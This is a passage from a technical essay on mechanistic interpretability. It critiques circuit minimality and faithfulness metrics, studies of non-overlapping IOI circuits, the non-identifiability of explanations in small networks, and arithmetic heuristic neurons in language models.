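Removing +1 from the first circuit leaves A and −1, which together give wrong outputs, so +1 has a high minimality score. The same goes for −1. All three parts pass the minimality test, even though A meets every criterion by itself. In the third circuit, removing +1 improves the circuit's score, but +1 still passes because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, which lets harmful parts pass too.

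Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. If they treat +1 and −1 as a single part, O, then removing O never changes the score, so the circuit of A and O is not minimal. If they split O in two, the same computation counts as minimal. The finer division hides unnecessary material in this case, although we would expect it to expose more.

Niels and Iván add that the verdict can flip back. Suppose another part, Σ, adds up +1 and −1 and passes on the result. They argue that Σ fails the test because removing it changes nothing, but that is true only when K is empty. If K contains −1, the remaining circuit gives wrong outputs, and removing Σ corrects them by blocking the +1. So Σ also passes under the full definition.

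They suggest scoring every group of parts instead of each part alone. This solves the problem in their example, because removing +1 and −1 together never has an effect. But a circuit has far too many subsets to check, which was also the difficulty with the original completeness test.

### Small contributors fail one at a time

For an additive behaviour, the choice of K makes no difference. Removing v subtracts its contribution whatever else is missing, so a part's minimality score is the size of its contribution. In the earlier example of 400 equal parts with a total logit difference of 4, each part scores 0.01, or 0.25 per cent of the behaviour. Researchers have to choose a cut-off for a large score, and any cut-off above 0.25 per cent rejects all 400 parts, even though together they produce the whole behaviour. Testing groups doesn't help, because each single part also counts as a group.

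In the long-tailed case, where contributions are proportional to 1/rank, a cut-off of 1 per cent keeps the 15 largest parts. They recover about half of the behaviour, and the 385 rejected parts supply the rest. A circuit that recovers 85 per cent needs at least 149 parts, and the smallest of those contributes only 0.1 per cent, so no circuit can meet both the 85 per cent target and the 1 per cent cut-off.

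If all contributions are positive and every part must supply at least 1 per cent of the behaviour, a circuit can't have more than 100 parts. Researchers who set a cut-off for single parts therefore also limit the circuit's size before they know how many parts the model uses.

With accuracy as the metric, the 400 equal parts can all pass. Suppose again that their contributions vary independently between prompts, and let K be all the parts except v. With v off as well, the model can only guess between the two names. With v on, it is right on 69 per cent of prompts, so v has a minimality score of 19 percentage points. The same is true of each of the 400. (Ablation noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reduce this to less than one point.)

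Choosing a circuit by its accuracy also makes the choice arbitrary. Any 11 of these 400 parts are enough for 95 per cent accuracy, and there are about 9 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 11. Researchers could pick 36 such circuits with no part in common.

### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 small. They are a different team from the one that studied AND, OR and ADDER gates. They wanted to test the assumption that each ability of a model belongs to a single mechanism, or almost entirely to one, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Benchmarks that compare a circuit with one correct answer rely on this assumption.

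Their search builds on DiscoGP, a trained-mask method. Each edge e has a learnable number lₑ, and σ(lₑ), which lies between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability that the mask keeps the edge. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_fidelity + λₛ · L_sparsity + λ_c · L_complete + λₒ · L_overlap

The first term rewards doing the task, the second is the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges, and the third favours circuits whose complement can't do the task. The overlap term is new:

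L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(lₑ), summed over edges e in R

Here R is the set of edges in circuits already found, and |E| is the number of edges in the whole network. Keeping an edge normally adds a penalty proportional to λₛ. If the edge is in R, the search can still use it, but the penalty rises to one proportional to λₛ + λₒ.

Chen, Jin and colleagues evaluate these circuits with every other edge set to zero, and they call a circuit that still works this way a sheaf. This test is stricter than resampling, but they measure success by accuracy, which does not reflect the size of the margin.

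Chen, Jin and colleagues found two IOI circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100 per cent accuracy. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent, which they describe as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

Most of the other tasks come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. "Margaret is describing" should continue with "herself", for example, and "This woman sees these" with "eyes". The last column below gives the number of edges common to 20 circuits found with the penalty:

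| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty | Edges in all 20 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 37 |
| Reflexive pronouns, gender | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 |
| Reflexive pronouns, number | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 |
| "This" and "these" with nouns | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 |
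| The same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 9 |
| The same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 22 |
| The same, with both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 25 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 |

Without the penalty, the circuits from two runs that differ only in their random seeds overlap by about 20 per cent, far more than chance, so the search selects some edges more often than others. It can usually omit these edges with little loss of accuracy, although on the grammar tasks one circuit of the pair is up to 7 points worse than the other.

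The two IOI circuits mostly contain the same components but connect them in different ways. They include 68 and 73 per cent of the heads and other nodes in the graph, and these sets overlap by 64 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for random sets of the same sizes. Someone who described a mechanism by its heads, as Wang and colleagues did, would therefore see a much smaller difference between the circuits.

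The results were similar in another small model, Pythia-160M. Its IOI circuits were larger, with 2,215 edges on average, and reached only about 80 per cent accuracy. All 20 circuits had 39 edges in common.

### Twenty circuits with 11 edges in common

The 20 IOI circuits found with the penalty in GPT-2 small each have 929 edges, and their average accuracy is 99.6 per cent. Only 11 edges appear in all 20 circuits, and 7,382 appear in at least one. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

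The paper's edge counts are evidence against its conclusion. Adding a circuit can't increase the number of edges that all the circuits share. That number falls to 11 with the sixteenth circuit and stays there for the last four, even though the penalty discourages reuse. Just three random circuits of this size would share fewer than one edge on average. An appendix also describes the edges common to repeated runs as "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

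The twentieth circuit has 824 edges, of which only 141 hadn't appeared in any earlier circuit. If 824 edges had been chosen at random, about 640 would have been new. The circuits repeatedly draw on the same pool of edges, which makes up less than a quarter of the network. The task seems to have a few edges that nearly every circuit needs and several thousand that can partly replace one another.

### How much depends on the test

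Accuracy is an especially permissive way to compare circuits, as the example with 36 separate circuits shows. Chen, Jin and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They ran Edge Pruning repeatedly with two training objectives. The first was a cross-entropy loss that concerns only the task's answers, and the second was KL divergence from the full model:

| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Average size | Accuracy |
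|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Cross-entropy | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstring | Cross-entropy | 0.109 | 329 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

With KL divergence, every circuit contains the same core, which makes up about 45 per cent of an average circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues think this stability is misleading, because KL divergence makes the search keep edges that have nothing to do with the task. That may well be part of the explanation, but we would also expect more overlap if many circuits can pick the right name and far fewer can reproduce the model's confidence in it. Training on the error in the logit difference for each prompt could help separate these explanations, since it would test the strength of the preference while ignoring the rest of the vocabulary.

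The choice of ablation also affects how much the circuits differ. The order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Chen, Jin and colleagues varied it while keeping the threshold at 0.00398. When they ablated with values from corrupted prompts, the IOI circuits had 353 edges on average and shared 174. With zero ablation, the circuits had 2,195 edges on average and shared 302, out of 6,951 that appeared in at least one circuit. Some dependence on order is unsurprising if the network has redundant edges. Edge attribution patching gave different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed.

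More basically, training a mask can find any subset of edges that does the task, whether or not the intact model works that way. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are all active in normal operation. Activations do flow through all these edges in an ordinary run, but showing that a circuit works with everything else set to zero doesn't show that the full model's answer depends on it.

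The complement scores give a reason to doubt that the two IOI circuits, A and B, are independent mechanisms. Removing A reduces the model's accuracy to 46.2 per cent, slightly below chance, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. If B worked independently in the normal model, we might expect the model to still do the task. Perhaps B depends on the 96 edges it shares with A, or perhaps edges outside both circuits interfere once A is gone. The training objective could also have produced this result directly, since it favours circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task.

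In either case, a good complement score doesn't rule out another circuit. The complement of A fails at the task even though it contains nearly all of a circuit that does the task perfectly by itself.

### The three-edge circuit

To look for an essential core, Chen, Jin and colleagues took the edges that several IOI circuits had in common and kept those on a path from input to output. With 11 edges left, accuracy was still above 90 per cent. They then searched these 11 exhaustively and found a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent:

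input → first MLP layer → head 7 in layer 10 → output

The second edge reaches only the head's value input, which determines what the head copies. The query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, are zero, so the head should attend equally to every position. It therefore reads the repeated name twice and the other name once. If it lowers the score of each name it reads, the name that occurs once, which is the correct answer, ends up with the higher score. Head 7 in layer 10 is in fact one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The three edges therefore probably solve the task by counting repetitions, using a head that normally lowers the correct name's score. An accuracy of 86.7 per cent is weak evidence that a circuit works the way the model does.

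Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the three-edge core seems essential only when researchers treat IOI as one task. On the whole task, removing the three edges from the circuits found earlier lowers average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and a search that isn't allowed to use them finds no circuit above 80 per cent. Chen, Jin and colleagues then split IOI into its two templates. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the right answer is the second name. In the other template, Mary buys the flowers and the right answer is the first name. For each template separately, they found accurate circuits that use less than 3.5 per cent of the network and none of the three edges.

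This reply isn't convincing, because each half is an easier task than IOI. Within one template, the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit can succeed by copying the name in that position without detecting the repetition. Circuits that solve the halves separately therefore don't show that anything can replace the three edges when both templates are mixed.

The second argument comes from removing the edges from the otherwise intact model:

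| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen, Jin and colleagues take the second row as evidence that no single edge is essential. But the pattern is puzzling, because the three edges form a chain. Cutting the last edge stops the head from writing directly to the output, so cutting an earlier one as well should do little further damage, yet accuracy falls far below chance. It's also surprising that the model keeps 99.9 per cent accuracy without the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, an edge that Hanna and colleagues found necessary for subject–verb agreement.

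The paper doesn't explain these results. It describes removing edges from the three-edge circuit, where cutting any edge would break the only path, but the accuracies come from the full model. Without an explanation, these results are weak evidence against an essential core.

### What the theorem proves

Chen, Jin and colleagues also argue mathematically that models will have several faithful circuits with little overlap. Their argument assumes that each component adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, whatever else is switched on, and it ignores normalisation. Each component's contributions then form a list of D numbers, one for each combination of prompt and logit. The effect of a circuit is the sum of its components' lists.

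The next step counts circuits. With E components to choose from, there are C(E, s) different circuits of size s, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from E. If no single contribution is larger than B, every total lies between −sB and sB. Dividing this range into cells of width δ gives at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

combinations of cells, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must fall into the same one, so their logits differ by no more than δ (apart from errors in the linear approximation). This is the pigeonhole principle.

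Finally, suppose the logit of the full model's preferred answer always leads by at least γ. A circuit that changes every logit by less than γ/2 has the same preferred answer on every input, so its accuracy is exactly the same as the model's.

As stated, the theorem assumes that two sets of components with low overlap and nearly equal totals exist. What it derives is that both sets are faithful. The appendix then tries to show that such a pair exists. The pigeonhole step alone guarantees only two distinct circuits, which could differ in a single component. A later step does give a pair with low overlap, but under a stricter condition:

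C(E, s) / K > 1 + V

V is an upper limit on how many circuits of the same size overlap heavily with any given circuit. If combinations of cells contain more than V circuits on average, at least one combination must contain two circuits that have little in common.

Even then, the argument only shows that the two circuits are close to each other. Both could be wrong in the same way. The counting doesn't show that they are also close to the full model, so that remains an assumption.

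The counting condition is also very hard to meet. The proof counts whole heads and MLP layers, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 components. Circuits with 78 components are the most numerous, and there are about 2¹⁵² of them. K is at least 2 to the power D, so even the weaker condition fails when D is above 152. With three cells per value instead of two, it fails above 95. The readout in the paper covers the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, so a single prompt already puts D far above these limits. Counting circuits of 1,158 edges out of 32,491 would raise the limit to about 7,200 values, still too few for one prompt.

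Low-overlap circuits may still be common, because the condition is sufficient for their existence but not necessary. A model with many equal contributions has many of them even when the condition doesn't hold. However, the searches are much better evidence about GPT-2 small than the theorem is.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means the rules for a valid explanation allow only one. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

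Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they then listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations.
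- **Algorithm first.** They started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's value with its value on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted for every pair of inputs.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

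As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are too low, because Méloux and colleagues searched only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first match.

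Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do many more tasks, and these two differences have opposite effects on that number. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

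The counts of circuit-first explanations probably exaggerate the disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs four right answers to count as perfect. Some rival labellings are also equivalent in practice. In one example from the appendix, a neuron receives A, which is 0 only if both inputs are 1, and B, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. In one explanation, the neuron's label is "A or B", and in another it is "A". These labels disagree only when A is 0 and B is 1, which never happens, but Méloux and colleagues count them as two explanations.

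This objection is weaker against the algorithm-first search, which changes the neurons' values rather than only observing them. But that search still accepted two different formulas for the same network.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues see the earlier work as evidence about how neural networks store information in overlapping form, not as direct evidence about circuits in transformers. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

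They are less certain that it needs solving. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not care whether an explanation is unique, as long as it works. For those who do care, choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, because it didn't single out one explanation in the experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest combining several criteria and using stricter tests, including one that requires researchers to justify each part they leave out. They also consider that some ambiguity may remain, as it does in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics make the same predictions.

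Different circuits for a spread-out behaviour can be compatible, though. Two different lists of 11 contributors out of 400 can both be accurate. They conflict only if researchers present each list as the whole mechanism.

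## Arithmetic in language models: thousands of neurons with small effects

Researchers have explained addition in neural networks both as one compact algorithm and as thousands of partial rules, so it is a useful behaviour for seeing what circuit scores measure. The compact explanation comes from a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that totals start again from 0 on reaching 113. The trained network turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer c with a sum of waves of the form

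cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and w is one of five frequencies. All five waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies instead, it improved slightly.

Other networks spread the same task across more frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention learned every distinct frequency available, about half as many as there are numbers. Language models have to do arithmetic with whatever they learned from general text, and their mechanism looks much less tidy.

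### From attention heads to neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models without training them further on arithmetic: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "226 - 68 =", covered the four basic operations, mostly with numbers from 0 to 300. They used 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, and kept only prompts the model answered correctly. The results below are for Llama 3 8B unless another model is named.

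They first replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". Few heads had much effect, but most MLP layers did. Three heads matter for all four arithmetic operations, and each copies one part of the prompt (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position. MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A simple classifier could predict the answer accurately only at the final position, and only from about layer 16 of 32 onwards.

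The resulting circuit contains 22 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and all 32 MLP layers, which have about 459,000 neurons in total. Like the IOI circuit, it is small only in its number of attention heads. Its faithfulness is 0.96 when everything else is mean-ablated. Addition, subtraction and division need only six heads each, while multiplication needs 20 to reach a faithfulness of 0.90.

Nikankin and colleagues then measured the effect of each neuron in the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards. They kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer and mean-ablated the others. The neurons they kept make up about 1.5 per cent of each layer, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, and they report that these are enough for high faithfulness.

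They did this separately for each operation because, in their words, "roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique". This overstates the difference. The figure appears to come from the overlap between the sets for two operations, which on average share 54 per cent of the neurons in either set. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap share about 2,240, so 70 per cent of the neurons for one operation also belong to the other.

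### How partial rules can add up to 158

Nikankin and colleagues call these neurons heuristics. Each fires for a particular pattern in the numbers, and many raise the logits of a range of plausible answers. For "226 - 68 =", one neuron in the first MLP layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. A neuron in layer 24 fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even. A neuron in layer 29 that detects results divisible by 8 should not fire, because the answer is 158. A neuron in layer 30 that detects two equal numbers and promotes 0 should not fire either, because 226 and 68 differ.

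None of these rules is enough to pick out 158, but a sum of them can be. Suppose that four rules apply, all of types that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and that each adds 1 to the logit of every answer it fits:

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 178 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
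| Result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

158 scores highest because it is the only number that fits all four rules. It leads by only 1 because most of its support also goes to wrong answers.

Nikankin and colleagues labelled the real neurons by comparing each one with a fixed list of rules. For a rule that applies to k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active, or contributed most to the right answer, and accepted the label if the rule applied to at least 60 per cent of them. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

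The test is much easier to pass for some rules than for others. "The first number is even" applies to about half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would match it on about 50 per cent of prompts. A rule about multiples of 13 is very hard to match by chance. The 91 per cent is the share of neurons that resemble some rule on the list, and it doesn't measure how much of their activity the rules explain.

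### Removing one rule, or all the rules for one prompt

In the first knockout experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons labelled with a particular rule to zero. They tested the model on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts where the rule applied, and by less on the others. They zeroed the same neurons for both groups, so general damage to the network can't easily explain the difference.

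The fall of only 29 points is what we would expect if the model adds up partial rules. In the table above, removing the rule for even results leaves 158 in the lead, since any number that ends in 8 is even anyway. Removing the rule about division by 3 ties it with 168 and 178. Real prompts match many more than four rules, so losing one should shrink the right answer's lead on most prompts and reverse it on some. Nikankin and colleagues add that some neurons don't fire on every prompt their rule covers, so removing them does no harm on the prompts they miss.

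But the result doesn't show that the network lacks an algorithm. The modular-addition network also adds up partial evidence, since each of its five waves raises the scores of some wrong answers along with the right one. Removing one wave would shrink the right answer's lead there too.

In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues worked out which rules applied to each prompt and its correct answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons labelled with rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

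If 200 neurons per layer contributed equally on every prompt, removing 25 would take away an eighth of their total contribution and probably leave most answers unchanged. The observed effect is much larger, which suggests that a small part of the circuit makes most of the contribution on any one prompt. If so, the circuit is large partly because different prompts use different neurons.

Pythia gets only 43 per cent of arithmetic prompts right, and only 4 per cent of subtractions. Even its correct answers may have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives, which would have made them easy for the knockouts to change. But the knockouts had a more pronounced effect in the larger Llama model, which gets 88 per cent of prompts right, so small margins are unlikely to fully explain the effect.

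Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the smaller Llama model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This fits the idea that errors come from weak support rather than missing rules. However, the difference is small, and the comparison leaves out how much support the wrong answers received, which also affects the correct answer's lead.

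### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means here

The knockouts used accuracy, but the faithfulness scores used the normalised logit, NL:

NL = logit of the correct token / largest logit of any token

Faithfulness is the usual recovered fraction with NL as the metric. For the full model, NL is always 1, because the tests include only prompts that it answers correctly. Suppose that a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 18 and a wrong answer the top logit of 20, so its NL is 0.9. If NL is 0.5 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is

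(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

The circuit gets 80 per cent for a wrong answer, to which it assigns about seven times the probability of the right one.

NL and faithfulness are both 1 on any prompt that the circuit gets right, however narrowly. An average faithfulness of 0.96 therefore shows that the circuit got some prompts wrong, but not how many. Its accuracy would be 96 per cent if its wrong answers scored no better than the fully ablated model's. It would be zero if the circuit narrowly missed on every prompt, with a logit of 19.6 for the correct answer and 20 for the top one. Nikankin and colleagues use faithfulness as a proxy for accuracy and conclude that the circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance, but the score doesn't establish this. Their appendices give accuracy for the full models but not for any circuit.

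The normalised logit shares accuracy's main weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how far ahead the right answer is. In the earlier example of 400 equal parts, the 11 parts that usually pick the right name would score at least as high on the normalised logit as on accuracy, because it gives partial credit for near misses.

Other work suggests that the true accuracy of such circuits could be fairly high. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) kept 1 per cent of the neurons in GPT-J (4,587) and mean-ablated the rest. The model still correctly answered 80 per cent of prompts that asked it to add two numbers below 100. This result measures accuracy directly, but it can't replace the missing figures because the task is easier and the model is different.

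Coarser circuits also score well on other measures. *MIB* found recovered fractions close to 1 for arithmetic in Llama 3.1, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports 0.92 for a 5 per cent circuit in an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### The same sums as symbols, text and code

All the prompts in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* were bare symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons of three Llama models separately for each form. They then tested the neurons that ranked highly in all three forms. For addition and subtraction, these shared neurons came close to full faithfulness with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division needed more.

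These scores also use the normalised logit. They are harder to interpret because a score of 0 represents a model with every head and MLP neuron ablated, but the circuit test leaves all the heads and every layer before the sixteenth intact. A circuit with no late neurons might therefore score above 0. Random sets of the same size are a better baseline, and the shared neurons consistently beat them. Removing the shared neurons also did rapid damage, while removing random ones had little effect.

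Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the wrong additions and subtractions. For multiplication it corrected 80 to 85 per cent, and copying random neurons corrected almost none.

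This result has the advantage of measuring accuracy. But the copied activations come from a run with the same numbers, in layers where the answer is already partly computed, so copying them may simply transfer the answer. The experiment shows that these neurons carry enough information to determine the output, but it is weaker evidence that they compute the answer from the two numbers.

The rules assigned to a neuron often changed between forms. In the larger model, an average of only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three forms. That is far more than chance, and partial agreement was much higher. Still, a label such as "result in a range" may describe a neuron's behaviour better on one kind of prompt than on another.

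### Rules or waves

A rival account describes addition in language models with waves, as in the modular network. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to 99.74 per cent accuracy on sums of numbers up to 260. They treated its logits for all possible answers as a sum of waves along the number line. For "Put together 15 and 93", long waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108, while short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by the period. The sum of five waves is enough to single out 108. MLP layers mostly supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention layers mostly the remainders.

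Kantamneni and Tegmark found similar structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. In their account, these models represent a number on a helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn this into an answer.

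The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is following a wave of period 10, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following the peak of a longer wave. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. The thousands of rules might therefore be reducible to a few waves.

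The Fourier features don't explain everything, though. Nikankin and colleagues found multiplication neurons that respond to multiples of 13, which matches none of the four periods, and they regard these features as one part of a larger mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried six tasks, and on three of them, including whole-number division, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations. They also couldn't isolate the step that performs the addition by combining two helices into one.

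### Is 1.5 per cent of the neurons a small circuit?

For locating arithmetic within the late layers, 1.5 per cent of the neurons is a small share, since researchers can set aside the rest. The comparisons with random sets show that the choice of neurons matters. Probably even fewer matter for a single prompt.

The 3,200 neurons per operation are a lot to understand, because each has its own rule and there are more than 100 times as many of them as there are heads in the IOI circuit. The percentage also excludes most of the neurons that the test left on. Nikankin and colleagues ablated neurons only from layer 16 onwards, so every neuron in the first half of the network's MLP layers stayed on, which is about half of the total. They later found that 1 per cent of the neurons in the first MLP layer is enough, but this still leaves the next 15 layers intact.

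However, thousands of neurons needn't mean thousands of separate ideas. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* identifies 610 neurons that detect particular arrangements of pieces almost perfectly. Removing one of them from the middle layers typically lowered the probability of the move it supports by only 1.5 per cent. Removing one from the last layer instead raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15 per cent on average.

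According to the post, the network probably relies on many independent rules, though a single compact algorithm may also exist alongside them. One reader replies that any algorithm looks like this when all its steps run in parallel. A program that checks every square in turn has a short description, but a network has to do all the checks at once, in different neurons. Othello has 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, and all of them follow from one rule about lines of pieces. On this view, a set of heuristics is itself an algorithm if a short rule can generate it.

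A behaviour can also look spread out because researchers describe it in an unsuitable way. Earlier work concluded that networks need all frequencies for modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a few are enough if each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their logarithms, so the network's algorithm becomes a form of addition.

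We don't yet know whether the 3,200 neurons have a similarly short description. A direct test would replace every neuron with the rule it was labelled with and check whether the model still does arithmetic correctly. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't replace them with their rules. The fitted waves in GPT-J come closest to this test, but they cover only addition.

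## How the choice of units changes the size of a circuit

If the arithmetic neurons have a short description, it may use units other than neurons. A circuit's size is the number of units in it, and researchers choose the units: attention heads, whole MLP layers, neurons, learned features or even single weights. A behaviour could look distributed only because its real parts don't match the chosen units, or it could need many parts however researchers divide the network.

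### Two neurons or one feature

Suppose a behaviour depends on two neurons with activations h₁ and h₂. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score is

score = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

Each neuron recovers half of the behaviour, so a faithful circuit needs both. We can also describe the same activations by their average and half their difference:

u = (h₁ + h₂) / 2
v = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

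The score is now just u. If researchers can ablate u and v separately, a circuit containing only u recovers the whole score, although the network has not changed. The 400 equal parts in the earlier example could also be replaced by one unit if they are neurons in one layer, because a single direction that adds them up recovers the whole behaviour.

Choosing units to fit a behaviour makes it too easy to get a small circuit. Apart from normalisation, the logit difference depends on only one direction in the final residual stream. A researcher who keeps only that direction recovers 100 per cent of any behaviour measured by logit difference with one unit, but learns nothing about how the model reached its answer. A small circuit is informative only if researchers chose the units without reference to the behaviour they are testing.

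Describing a network in new units doesn't reduce the computation it performs. Suppose two neurons compute h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0) from an input x. Their sum is |x|, so if later layers use only |x|, one feature carries the behaviour. But no single neuron of this type can compute |x| from x, because its output can't rise both as x increases and as x decreases. A circuit that explains how the network produces |x| therefore needs both neurons, even though one feature is enough to describe what the later layers use.

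### Heads and MLP layers

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of neurons. They tested five models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked all units by estimated effect and kept the top 10 per cent. Each task's circuit consists of the units they kept on at least half of its prompts.

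They then asked whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and whether they are specific to their task. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average loss on that task when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits instead.

| Units | Search method | Share of a prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
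|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
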